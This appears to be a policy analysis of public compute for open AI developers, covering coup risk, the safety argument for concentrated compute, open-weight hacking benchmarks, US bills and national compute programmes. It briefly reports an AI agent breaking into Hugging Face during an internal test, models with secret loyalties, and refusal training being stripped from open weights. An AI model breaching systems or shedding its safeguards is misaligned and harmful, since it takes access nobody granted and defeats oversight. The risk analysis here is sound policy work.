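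The argument depends on AI outperforming top human experts at tasks such as military strategy and hacking. In April 2025, Forethought said such AI was far beyond the systems of the time but plausible within five to ten years. The first two routes also require armies or governments to hand important work to AI without adequate safeguards. Forethought expects close scrutiny of military AI but thinks competition between countries could rush it into use.

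Giving open developers more compute would not address the risk of a robot army that obeys only the president. Forethought advises buying military AI from several suppliers and making sure that no single person commands enough of it to stage a coup. Auditors looking for secret loyalties in a model would need its weights, training data and code, as well as chips. A fully open model comes with everything except the chips, but people plotting a coup would be unlikely to publish their model.

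Wider access to compute would help most against the risk of a few people having the best AI to themselves, since their advantage shrinks if everyone else has something nearly as good. But the models to worry about may be ones nobody outside the company has seen. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes a scenario in which an executive and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted use of their company's next system and gradually use it to gain power. Open models are months behind the closed models companies have released, and further behind unreleased ones.

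Such a delay could matter much more if AI sped up AI research. With efficiency improving sixfold a year, a three-month lead is equivalent to having about 1.6 times as much compute. If progress became four times as fast, the same lead would be equivalent to having six times as much. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that a company or country could turn a temporary lead into permanent dominance, for example by shaping regulation in its favour. An open lab with 10,000 H100s would be unlikely to keep up, because it would have about 0.6% of the compute that OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

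Several developers near the frontier would be a better check, because each could examine the others' systems and none would have the strongest AI to itself. Forethought thinks the risk is much higher with a single leading project, but still serious with several. Adding another developer near the frontier would require far more compute than any grant programme for small teams, and if that developer released its models, plotters could download them too.

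A cheaper measure is to give chips to the institutions that are supposed to restrain leaders. Forethought wants legislatures to build their own technical expertise. A parliament with a few servers and a good open model, even one six months old, could study the government's AI plans without asking the president or an AI company for help.

### Public compute and state control

Forethought counts heads of state and military officials, as well as the leaders of AI companies, among the likely leaders of a coup. Moving compute from companies to a government could therefore give it to people who are equally dangerous. Forethought advises against a single centralised national AI project unless it is needed to reduce other risks.

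The US government controlled access to AI in 2026 without owning the labs' chips. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, relays a July CNBC report that the administration was choosing which organisations could use the labs' restricted models. The White House called the arrangement voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed. The government's aims may also have gone beyond security. According to Bove (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. In *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6*, Combs reports that John Coleman of FIRE, an American free-speech group, called the restrictions a "power grab".

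Keeping compute in private hands therefore does not reliably prevent state control, but it did leave Anthropic able to object. The company published its disagreement on the day of the order and called for a transparent process set out in law. A developer that ran entirely on government chips would have risked its next allocation by doing the same.

The size of a public programme matters less than how much its users depend on it. Ten thousand H100s would be about 0.06% of the AI compute running at the end of 2025, far too little to give a government control over AI in general. But if a country's open developers could get no other chips, officials would have a great deal of power over them, and could favour political allies or quietly decline to renew a grant. A body that controlled a large share of all advanced chips would be much more dangerous.

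The government's control also depends on how it provides the compute. If it pays for one training run and the developer publishes the weights, a later government can't take them back, but it can cut off a developer or users who need a state computer every day. Clear published criteria, independent reviewers and more than one funder would make it harder for a government to punish a critic.

A government can also pay for compute without running it. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that the people who contribute to and use AI resources govern them together, as some villages have long managed shared pastures and fisheries. Members would help set the rules, and compliance monitors would answer to the members. One precedent is BigScience, a research collaboration that trained an openly licensed language model on a publicly funded supercomputer.

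The political economist Elinor Ostrom, whose work Garrido-Merchán builds on, found that such groups tend to last when outside authorities respect their right to organise themselves. A group that borrows a state's computer depends on that state continuing to respect this right. The group would be safer if it owned its chips or had chips in several countries.

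## The safety argument for keeping large-scale computing in few hands

Some people who worry about dangerous AI want only a few developers to have the compute for the largest training runs. They may agree that concentrated control is a problem and still think that five powerful labs are safer than a world where anyone can download what those labs build. Their argument against public funding has three premises and a conclusion:

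1. The largest training runs may produce models that can do great harm, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a power grid.
2. A government can supervise a few developers more easily than many.
3. Once a developer releases a model's weights, nobody can recall them.
4. Governments should therefore not pay for open training at that scale.

Someone could accept all three premises and still reject the conclusion, because a grant does harm only if it gives people a dangerous ability they would otherwise have lacked or gained later. The argument is missing the premise that grants would do this, and much of the disagreement is about that premise.

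### Marginal risk

In 2023 the argument rested mostly on forecasts. Elizabeth Seger, Noemi Dreksler and colleagues argued in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) that some future models would probably be too dangerous to release openly, at least at first. They did not object to releasing most models openly. For the dangerous ones, they looked for other ways to get the benefits of openness, such as gradual release and supervised access for researchers.

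In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues asked the narrower question of how much risk an open model adds to what people can already do with closed models and older technology. They call this the marginal risk. A model that can write a fraudulent email adds little if criminals already write good ones. To estimate marginal risk, a researcher has to pick a specific threat, find out how serious it is without open models and how well existing defences work, and then measure what open models add. Kapoor and colleagues found that most studies of misuse had skipped some of these steps. They judged the marginal risk low for automated discovery of software flaws and considerable for fake sexual images of real people.

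The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, applied the same test later in 2024. NTIA's *Recommendations* found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out restrictions permanently. The agency wanted the government to choose warning signs for each risk, with a threshold and a planned response. It also suggested subsidies for open models, so it evidently thought the government could subsidize some of them while monitoring them for risks.

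### How far behind open models are at hacking

The evidence on hacking has changed since 2024. In April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, recorded some of its largest jumps in hacking ability, from the closed models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, tested two open-weight models on 70 short tasks and on simulated networks that the models had to break into unaided.

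GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well on the short tasks as the best closed models released four months earlier. On a 32-step attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. For most of 2025, AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months. The simulated networks had no defenders watching them, so these results don't show that GLM-5.2 could break into a well-guarded company.

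Other estimates are similar. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put open-weight models six to seven months behind closed ones at hacking, with GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, Lyptus Research measured how long the hacking tasks that models can complete would take a human. That time has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, and open models trailed closed ones by the same 5.7 months, so the best open models could complete tasks about half as long as the best closed models.

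The gap also depends on the kind of hacking. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports a test in which GLM-5.3 was slightly better than Anthropic's Mythos 5 at finding flaws. In a six-hour test of building attacks, GLM-5.3 completed 130 tasks and Mythos 5 completed 247.

AISI treats the lag between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare. If open models follow six or seven months behind, they would match April's closed models in October or November, and defenders would have until then to fix the flaws that attackers could soon find. A grant that cut the lag from six months to two would give defenders four fewer months.

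Attackers use open models. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Dream researchers found open-source AI agents behind an automated attack on Taiwan's government. Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users, and the model turned them into working attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000 each. Neither result measures marginal risk, because the same attacks might have been possible with a closed model or by hand. But it's much harder than in 2024 to call the marginal risk low.

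Defenders use these models too. Z.ai published a list of 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects when it released GLM-5.3. The industry letter of July 2026, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, argues that defenders need models as good as the attackers'. That is true, but defenders can often get a closed model before attackers do. They lose that head start when an equally good open model comes out, because attackers get it on the same day.

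Biological risk is harder to judge. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, the non-profit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind leading closed models on biology tasks and refused none of the dangerous ones. A would-be attacker would still need materials and laboratory skill, and a test on a computer can't measure how much a model helps with those.

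### Is it easier to supervise a few developers?

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues that frontier training is unusually easy to supervise because it needs huge, visible data centres and only five to ten companies in the world can afford it. Belfield would first have companies notify the government before a very large training run. Later they would submit a risk assessment, and eventually they might need approval.

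Keeping large-scale computing in few companies has not guaranteed good supervision so far. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes how an agent built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The breach began in an internal test of an unreleased OpenAI model, so a regulator that checked only released models would have missed it. Large companies can also withhold evidence, as Anthropic did when it removed material from METR's report. But these are reasons to inspect closed labs more closely, and adding twenty labs with equally strong models would only give inspectors more work.

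The more serious difficulty is that a regulator can supervise only the companies under its authority. Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek, which have released most of the leading open models, do not answer to the US Commerce Department.

Public funding could make an open developer easier to supervise than a private lab until it publishes the model's weights. A government that pays for a training run knows about it before it starts and can make inspections a condition of the money. Once the developer releases the weights, the government would have to watch everyone who downloaded them.

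### What nobody can undo

The developer of a closed model can look for misuse, ban users, repair safeguards and withdraw the model. AISI points out that a developer permanently loses these options when it releases the weights. The developer can still train the model to refuse harmful requests, but anyone with the weights can usually train the refusals away. AISI's testers rarely had to do this. When DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, they tried again.

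Cost is not much of an obstacle either. At advertised prices, one long attempt on a simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

The July letter concedes that developers can't control weights once they are released, but argues that closed models are not inherently safe, because hackers can break in and outsiders can't see every fault. This is true, and stolen weights are as hard to recall as published ones. But the developer of a closed model can try to prevent theft, and can repair a faulty safeguard the next day. In June 2026 Anthropic switched off Fable 5 for every user, which no developer could have done with a model whose weights were public.

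Releasing a model's weights can't be undone, so it makes sense to wait when waiting will reveal something, as a few weeks of testing often will. But irreversibility is a weak reason to withhold a model that testers have found harmless. Permanent access also protects honest users from a shutdown like Fable's, and AISI needs open weights for some of its safety research.

### Why training compute is a poor measure of danger

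A government that accepted the safety argument might fund open training runs only up to some number of FLOP. Belfield gives the main reason for basing the limit on compute: nobody can test a model before it exists, but the developer knows roughly how much compute it will use. However, the number has several weaknesses as a guide to danger.

Post-training can make a model more dangerous without changing its base model. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2, and SemiAnalysis quotes the company's statement that "every gain comes from post-training". eWeek reports that the new hacking abilities emerged at that stage. A limit on initial training would have treated the two models as the same. Post-training can be cheap. DeepSeek turned V3 into R1 with about $400,000 worth of chip time, so a small grant could make an existing model considerably more dangerous, while a much larger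 grant might pay for a model that is good at translation but bad at hacking.

Distillation is a second problem because it lets a developer copy some of a stronger model's abilities without running the experiments that produced them. The developer's own compute then understates what its model can do.

The compute needed to train a model of a given capability is also falling. If efficiency keeps improving sixfold a year, matching a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today will, in two years, take less compute than DeepSeek used for V3. NTIA gave an early example of this trend: Meta's Llama 3 8B beat Llama 2 70B, a model almost nine times its size, on several tests.

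Even small specialised models can be dangerous. Sastry and colleagues list specialised models that need little compute among the limits of their approach. NTIA mentions Evo, a model that works with DNA and proteins and has about 7 billion parameters, well below the "tens of billions" in the US government's definition of a dangerous model at the time.

A model's abilities also depend on how much compute its user has. In Lyptus Research's tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex could complete hacking tasks that take a human 3.1 hours when it had a budget of two million tokens. Raising the budget to ten million, without changing the model's weights, increased that to 10.5 hours.

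Training compute is useful for deciding which models to examine first, as NTIA recommends, but falling below a compute threshold doesn't show that a model is safe for a government to fund.

### Would a similar model appear anyway?

Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, says that the cybersecurity agencies of the United States and four allies no longer believe anyone can keep AI's hacking abilities from malicious users, and Uren agrees. If they are right, refusing to fund open developers might not protect anyone.

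How much a grant adds to the risk depends on how the funded model compares with existing open models. In early December 2026, the best open-weight model was Chinese and about three months behind the closed frontier, while the best American one was about six months behind. If a US grant produced an open American model four months behind, attackers would gain very little, because they could already download the better Chinese model.

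Law-abiding users could gain a lot from non-Chinese open models, because many of them can't or won't use Chinese ones. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes a bill that would bar Chinese open-weight models from US government devices. Criminals can use Chinese models regardless of such rules, so they would probably gain less. This seems to be the best reply to the safety argument, but it applies only to models less capable than the best existing open ones.

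A funded model one month behind the frontier would be two months ahead of every other open model. Attackers would gain at least those two months. They might gain more, because other developers could build on the weights and, if the model were fully open, copy its methods.

The claim that similarly dangerous models will be openly available anyway is a prediction, and it may turn out wrong. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August, it gave access only to selected security partners, though Epoch AI was counting it among open-weight models by October. If Chinese labs began to keep their best models private, an American model that looked harmless when a government awarded the grant could be the most dangerous one available by the time it was finished. The government would need to compare it with other available models again just before release.

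Governments could also mislead one another into funding releases that none would have funded alone, if each acts because it expects the others to.

### Safer ways to spend the money

A government could pay for open models well behind the frontier. Sastry and colleagues would leave small-scale compute out of controls. But a fixed limit in FLOP would allow more capable models every year, so the government would have to keep lowering it. The government could instead require that a funded model be no better at hacking or weapons design than models people can already download.

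Governments could also fund computing power for defenders to search widely used software for flaws. This need not be expensive, since AISI spent $6.12 per task with GLM-5.2 and $15.17 with Opus 4.6 on tasks that both models solved every time. Somebody then has to repair the flaws, and many open-source projects depend on volunteers. The Firefox result shows that a published fix can help attackers until users receive it. A defence programme should therefore pay for repairs and fast updates as well as chips.

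Large grants could come with conditions. Before training, the developer would submit a risk assessment and show that it can protect the weights from theft. Evaluators would then test the finished model, including a copy they had modified to stop refusing harmful requests, because attackers would do the same. If the results were acceptable, the developer would first offer the model on its own servers, where it could watch for misuse, and publish the weights later.

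The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes giving frontier labs the antitrust protection they want in exchange for open models. The protection would let the labs cooperate against theft and distillation of their models. They would then release capable open-weight versions on a predictable schedule, after independent risk evaluations. The institute believes that some models are strong enough to compete with Chinese ones and still safe to publish, though it calls the range narrow. Users would get more open models without any need for public chips, but they would still depend on the largest labs for them.

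Conditions on funding have drawbacks. If testing took 60 days, an American model that was six months behind would be eight months behind on release, and its developer would have to pay its staff in the meantime. Evaluators can also miss abilities that users later add by post-training. The conditions bind only developers who take the money, and a well-funded lab near the frontier might refuse it.

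Supervised access to closed models could replace open models for some research. Researchers would work on the developer's servers under agreed rules, and the government could pay for the chip time. Such access is enough to test what a model will say or do. Studying what happens inside the model requires the weights, or tools that the company would have to provide. A company could also withdraw access after an embarrassing result unless the law prevented it. Supervised access would do little for a hospital that wants its own copy, or for anyone who hopes open models will lower prices.

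### How bills in Congress would treat open developers

None of the current US bills on frontier AI is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them, and Broadband Breakfast and MeriTalk describe two others.

| Bill | Main requirement | Likely effect on an open developer |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Transparency and outside checks, with more duties for larger developers | Few duties unless it trains above 10^26 FLOP (July text) |
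| SAFE AI Act | Government tests before a company uses or releases a model; liability for unintended actions | Possible liability for copies it can't control |
| MONITOR Act | Government approval before release | Approval would be permanent in practice |
| American AI Security Act | National Security Agency review, normally 30 days and at most 60 | A delay before it publishes weights |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Ability to shut systems down | Probably exempt, because it needs $500 million in yearly revenue from a system to qualify |

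The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced in July, sorts developers by compute, spending and revenue, with no separate category for open ones. Its compute threshold is 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. Trinity Large would be far below it. The ATOM Project's proposed lab, with 10,000 H100s, would cross it only by using about nine months of its compute on one model. *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that even a developer with no revenue would have to provide transparency and incident reports as soon as it crossed this threshold. The act would require published safety plans and yearly audits from developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI development and earned over $50 million in three years. Renting the ATOM lab's chips for three years would cost about $720 million, which is below that spending threshold.

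The July text also lists the release of weights as an example of a "substantial modification" that may require a new assessment of catastrophic risk. A closed lab therefore could not rely only on its earlier tests when publishing the weights of an old model.

Its definition of catastrophic risk uses a version of marginal risk. It leaves out information that people can get in similar form from a source "other than a foundation model". An open developer could not use this exception by pointing out that another open model already gives the same answers, though Kapoor and colleagues would count that model as part of the existing risk.

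The regulator could raise the threshold, according to Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026), but the July text gives no power to lower it. Better algorithms, however, allow smaller training runs to produce equally dangerous models. According to Kaplan, most of the Claude models released in 2026 would already fall below the threshold.

Liability may matter most to open developers. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. If that covered copies modified by strangers, few open developers could afford to release a strong model, even with public chips. If modified copies were excluded, developers would have less reason to make their models hard to misuse. The sponsors' announcement, Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026),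 does not mention open weights.

### Two possible mistakes

A government can err by funding a model that does serious harm or by refusing to fund a safe one. The second mistake would leave more of the most useful AI in the hands of a few companies.

Suppose a grant of $240 million would produce an open model worth $1 billion to its users, for a net benefit of $760 million. Suppose also that somebody might use the model for an attack that would cost $20 billion and would have been impossible otherwise. The grant is worth making if the chance of such an attack is below 3.8%, which is $760 million divided by $20 billion.

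Now suppose there is a 75% chance that a Chinese lab releases an equally good model at the same time. The funded model can then add to the danger only in the remaining 25% of cases. Its benefit falls by less than that, because some users won't use the Chinese model. If the funded model keeps half its value when both exist, the expected benefit is $625 million, and the grant is worth making as long as the chance of an attack is below 7.7%.

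Much larger disasters could dominate this calculation. If the model raised the chance of a $10 trillion pandemic by one in 10,000, the expected loss would be $1 billion. Lowering the chance of an equally costly seizure of power by the same amount would offset that loss. Nobody can estimate either change in risk to within a factor of ten. One in 10,000 is probably too large an increase in pandemic risk for a model that trails others already online, and probably too large a reduction in the risk of a seizure of power for a single lab with 10,000 H100s.

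Officials will tend to refuse grants even when the risks are small, because they may notice a mistaken approval more than a mistaken refusal. If an attacker used a publicly funded model, there would be an inquiry into who approved it, but nobody could point to the research or cheaper services that a refused grant would have produced.

A government can't reverse the release of a model, but it can reverse a refusal to support a training run the following year, though a lab that has lost its staff may be hard to rebuild. It can also pay for a training run without having to allow the model's release, as long as the grant states this from the start. If the finished model turned out to be too dangerous to publish, defenders and researchers could still use it on a secure server.

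## Public computing shared among many researchers and start-ups

A government can help open developers by paying for one large training run or by dividing chip time among hundreds of smaller projects. Most public schemes take the second approach. Governments set these schemes up mainly for academic science, so a start-up that wants to train and publish a model has to meet rules designed around university laboratories.

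The government buys chips for a supercomputer centre, or collects computing time and credits from companies. Researchers apply with a short proposal explaining what they want to do and how many GPU-hours it will take. Reviewers score the proposals, and the winners get an account on one of the machines, usually without any cash funding.

A grant of 50,000 GPU-hours normally limits how much computing a user can do and doesn't reserve particular chips. Users send jobs to a queue, and a program called a scheduler decides which runs next. It might favour jobs that have waited longest, or users who have had little computing time recently. *FAIR-Compute* (Zachariadis, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) compared such rules in a simulation based on the records of an American university computer. The average wait was 113 minutes when jobs ran in order of arrival, and 83 minutes with tuned priorities. No single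 setting was best for waiting times, fairness and full use of the machine, so whoever sets the priorities is making a policy choice among these goals.

Large training runs fit badly into a queue like this because a busy shared machine almost never has 1,000 chips free at once. The operator has to leave chips idle as they become free until there are enough to start the run.

### The American research resource

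The US National Science Foundation (NSF) launched the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) as a pilot in January 2024. It combines time on federally funded supercomputers with donations from companies and non-profits.

CSET estimated in 2024 that the NAIRR pilot's machines had about the capacity of 5,000 H100s. But 87.5% of that was in Summit, an old supercomputer due to close within months. *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI* (Nagar and Eaves, 2025) still used the 5,000 figure a year later, and said even that was probably too little for American researchers. In January 2026 the pilot's list of machines no longer included Summit. The listed machines had 1,360 chips of the H100's generation, spread over five computers, along with many older GPUs. The 30 people who want 2,048 chips for a month could not have got them from the pilot, even if it had no other users.

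CSET calculated that by mid-2024 the pilot had granted 3.3 million GPU-hours or node-hours (a node is a server with several chips). The part of this time that CSET could assign to particular machines would provide 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP at the chips' peak speed. At a more realistic 40% of peak, it would provide 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, enough to train Trinity Large once.

NSF has since paid for new chips at a centre in Illinois, which provide 2.6 million GPU-hours a year for NAIRR projects, according to ACCESS's *Investing in the Future of Research*. Those are hours on the older A100 chip, which is roughly half as fast as an H100, so they are equivalent to about 1.3 million H100-hours.

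*Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) describes how to apply. A team can submit a three-page proposal at any time, and at least two people review it in a roughly monthly round. A committee then matches successful projects to machines and may grant less than the team requested. The team hears within three months, waits another one to three weeks for its account, and has up to a year to use the time. It must file progress reports and a final report. Teams that only want to test their software can ask for a small start-up grant, which takes two weeks to approve and lasts up to three months.

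Reviewers want to see how applicants calculated the computing time they request. *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* (Michael and Middelkoop, 2025) presents a sample application from a team whose earlier work took about 500 GPU-hours per training run on A100s, or 250 on H100s. The team planned 200 runs, so it asked for 50,000 GPU-hours, plus time on another type of chip. Renting the GPUs would cost about $137,000 at October's H100 price. That would be a generous grant for a university group, but it is only 3% of the hours that Arcee needed for Trinity Large.

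Another of their examples asks for $16,000 of OpenAI tokens to run a public data service with a million users a month. A NAIRR grant can therefore consist entirely of access to a closed model. (Both are teaching examples, and typical grants may differ.)

Academics, non-profits and public agencies based in the United States can apply. Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *NAIRR Program* also lists start-ups and small businesses that hold federal grants. A company funded only by investors would probably need a university or non-profit partner, although some of the machines may accept commercial users.

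NAIRR requires openness, but it is unclear whether this extends to model weights. Dahan and colleagues say that research products must be openly available. According to Columbia University's *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot*, applicants' results must be open, and teams should publish them in the scientific literature or share them in some other way. A team that published a paper but kept its model's weights private might meet Columbia's version of the requirement but not the one Dahan and colleagues describe. NAIRR's priority areas also include open-source tools, models and datasets, which should help open developers that meet the other conditions.

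The NAIRR pilot was due to expire in January 2026, according to Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure*. In September NSF established a permanent NAIRR Operations Center, led by the San Diego Supercomputer Center together with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) puts the award at $35 million over five years. The money pays for a national portal, user support, training and coordination among suppliers, but not for a big new computer.

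About 900 research teams and educators used the pilot in its first two and a half years, or about 360 a year. If the centre takes on new users at the same rate, its $7 million a year comes to about $19,000 per new user. That could pay for a good deal of help with software, which many users need as much as chips.

### Regional hubs and the Genesis Mission

NSF also wants American states to build their own shared computers. *U.S. National Science Foundation State and Regional Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Hubs* (2026) offers about $100 million, probably in ten awards of $4–12 million over five years. NSF will pay for technical staff, training and coordination, but not for chips or cloud time. Each group of universities must raise the money for those from its state, companies or philanthropists, and show that the computing power will be available for all five years. New York's universities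 already share a state-backed computer, Empire AI.

This design makes NSF's money go further, but it favours regions that already have wealthy donors or a willing state government. NSF asks applicants to explain how they will serve smaller institutions and community colleges. The first deadline was 4 November 2026, so nobody knows yet whether poorer regions can raise the money. NSF encourages hubs to share teaching materials but has no general requirement that they release models.

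The Genesis Mission, the Trump administration's programme for using AI in science, involves much larger sums. MeriTalk reports that eleven companies pledged a combined $2.4 billion to it on 8 October 2026. FedScoop's *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits* describes the pledges as a mixture of AI tools and compute credits, which could cover anything from time on thousands of chips to a chatbot subscription.

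| Company | Pledge | What it probably consists of |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, AMD | $1.5 billion | Chip time, hardware or software, in unknown proportions |
| OpenAI, Anthropic | $350 million | Mostly credits for closed models |
| Google | $150 million | Chip time, closed models or both |
| Amazon Web Services (AWS) | $50 million | Cloud credits over three years |
| AMP, Emerald AI, Armada, Crusoe, Micron | $350 million | Computing and related products |

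The AWS pledge, about 2% of the total, is the only one whose form has been published. Nvidia made the largest pledge, $1 billion. According to NSF, Nvidia's earlier gift to NAIRR was worth $30 million, of which $24 million was computing. If computing makes up the same share of the new pledge, Nvidia would provide $800 million of computing, or about 290 million GPU-hours at October's H100 price. That is enough to run 33,000 H100s for a year and far more than everything NAIRR has offered. But companies often value donations at list price, so the real amount could be much smaller.

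Credits for closed models can help a chemist search the literature or write code, but they are of little use to developers of open models, because OpenAI and Anthropic restrict using their models' outputs to build competitors. The pledges are meant for federal agencies and their research partners, and neither MeriTalk nor FedScoop mentions a requirement of open release.

### Britain's larger grants

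The United Kingdom's AI Research Resource (AIRR) works much like NAIRR, but some of its grants are big enough to train a serious model. Its first two supercomputers were Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge, and UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national research funder, now also offers time on another, Zenith. StartupMag reports that UKRI expects to invest more than £350 million in Isambard-AI and Dawn by 2030. Isambard-AI's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI* and the individual calls describe several ways to apply for time.

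| Route | Intended users | GPU-hours per project | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | First-time users and people testing software | Up to 10,000 | 3 months |
| Rapid Access | Small and medium-sized firms | Up to 20,000 | 3 months |
| Innovator (closed January 2026) | Research organisations and firms | 50,000–150,000 | 6 months |
| AI for Science call | Scientific projects | 200,000–1 million | 6 months |
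| AI Open Access (closed July 2026) | Projects in priority areas of science | 50,000–1.4 million | 6 or 12 months |

Despite its name, AI Open Access is unrelated to open models. Its largest grant is 1.4 million GPU-hours, which would cost $3.8 million to rent at October's H100 price. Ai2 needed almost exactly that much to train the largest version of Olmo 3, including post-training. A British team could therefore train a good fully open model on a single grant, if its project counted as science and the operator let it use enough chips at once. Spread evenly over a year, the grant would keep only 160 chips running, whereas Ai2 used 1,024.

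None of these routes provides cash or is designed for open release. AIRR's general conditions require the work to take place in the UK and aim to benefit the country. Rapid Access even helps firms develop products that are not yet on sale.

The Open-Source AI Builder Fund, announced in June 2026, is the exception. It has 160,000 GPU-hours for selected teams from a hackathon that the government ran with Nvidia. The teams must be building open-source AI tools in the UK (Alford, 2026, *Open Source AI Builder Pack*). Each project gets 10,000 to 20,000 GPU-hours, so the fund can support between eight and sixteen projects. The government values the chip time at over £500,000, according to ITPro's *The UK is betting big on the power of open source AI*, so each grant is worth roughly £30,000 to £60,000.

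With 20,000 GPU-hours, a team could run 64 chips for 13 days. That might be enough to adapt an existing open model for a library or a hospital, the sort of project the government has in mind, but not to train a new model of any significant size. In the AI for Science call, UKRI offered 8 million GPU-hours, fifty times the size of the Builder Fund, but no cash.

### India, Canada and California

India's government subsidises the rental of chips owned by private companies. It approves data-centre firms by tender and pays up to 40% of an eligible user's bill, so that researchers, students and start-ups pay about 65 rupees an hour on average, less than a dollar. The scheme is part of the IndiaAI Mission, which the cabinet approved in March 2024 with about $1.25 billion for five years. In August 2025 Nagar and Eaves thought it was still at an early stage. By the end of that year the government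 reported that about 38,000 GPUs were available through it. Ordinary users don't have to publish what they build.

The discount lowers the price of chips but doesn't guarantee that any are available, and the Indian companies that Kawale and Srivastav described in 2026 still didn't have enough.

Canada refunds part of what companies spend on renting computing power. Its AI Compute Access Fund, worth up to C$300 million, took applications from small and medium-sized companies in June and July 2025. Grants range from C$100,000 to C$5 million and cover up to two-thirds of the cost of using Canadian cloud providers and half the cost of using foreign ones. Companies choose their own chips and suppliers. The fund is meant to help Canadian companies sell AI products, so open release is not a condition.

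California has planned a state computing cluster for researchers and start-ups, called CalCompute, but has not built it yet. The bill that provides for it, SB 53, became law in September 2025. The law sets up a group to design the cluster and report by 1 January 2027, but even this depended on the legislature providing money. Nagar and Eaves pointed out that the bill gave no specifics about the cluster, so the state still has to decide who would qualify, how large the grants would be and whether recipients would have to share their models.

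| Programme | Form of help | Open release | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR | Free chip time, cloud credits, model access | Required for results, less clear for weights | Becoming permanent |
| NSF regional hubs | Staff and training, if others pay for chips | Not a general condition | First proposals submitted |
| Genesis pledges | AI tools and credits | No known condition | Announced in October |
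| AIRR, general routes | Free chip time | Ignored | Running, with the largest call closed |
| Open-Source AI Builder Fund | Free chip time, mentoring, a little cash | Required | Launched in June |
| IndiaAI Mission | Discounted rental | Ignored for ordinary users | Launched, with about 38,000 GPUs at last report |
| AI Compute Access Fund (Canada) | Partial refund of rental costs | Ignored | First call closed in 2025 |
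| CalCompute | A planned state cluster | Undecided | Report due in January 2027 |

The schemes with the largest grants mostly have no provisions for open release, and the one fund created for open developers is tiny. A requirement to publish can apply to companies as well as universities. Nagar and Eaves report that companies can use the European Union's shared supercomputers free of charge if they commit to publishing the results of their work.

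### Cash or compute?

A government could give developers money instead of shared computing. Developers know best what they need, which may not be chips. The researchers in CSET's survey, for example, were more likely to want extra staff than extra compute. Cash can also pay for data, or for older and cheaper chips that suit the work.

The Builder Fund offers more than £500,000 of chip time but only £10,000 in cash, a stipend from Mozilla's charitable foundation that the teams chosen for mentoring will share. Someone who took part in the weekend hackathon may be unable to leave a job for three months to use 20,000 free GPU-hours.

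The main argument for giving teams compute rather than cash is that a government can buy it in bulk for less. In October 2026, Nebius's list price for an H100 was $4.50 an hour, compared with $2.74 in the index of completed rentals. A team with $50,000 could buy about 11,100 GPU-hours at the list price, while a government paying the index price could give the team about 18,200 for the same amount.

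That advantage depends on how much of its allocated time the team uses. With cash, the team pays only for the GPU-hours it wants and can spend the rest on something else. If it used less than 61% of the 18,200 GPU-hours, the cash would have bought at least as much computing as it used.

The case for providing compute instead of cash is stronger in a shortage. When on-demand chips were sold out in early 2026, a cash grant would not have helped a small team get any. If a government had given cash to every small developer at once, they would have bid against one another for the few chips left, and much of the subsidy would have gone to chip owners. A government that already owns chips, or has them under a long contract, can protect its users from such a shortage.

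Governments can also supervise the use of public computers more easily than the use of cash grants, because a public computer's operator can see who is running a very large job and stop it. With a cash grant, officials see only invoices, usually after the run. However, a hostile official could use the power to monitor and stop jobs to interfere with a developer.

Canada's refunds are a compromise between the two. The recipient chooses the supplier, but the refund covers only compute, and having to pay a share discourages waste. But that share can be too much for a team with no revenue. Under Canada's terms, a developer would still pay about $1.5 million for a final run that cost $4.4 million, like Trinity Large's at H100 prices.

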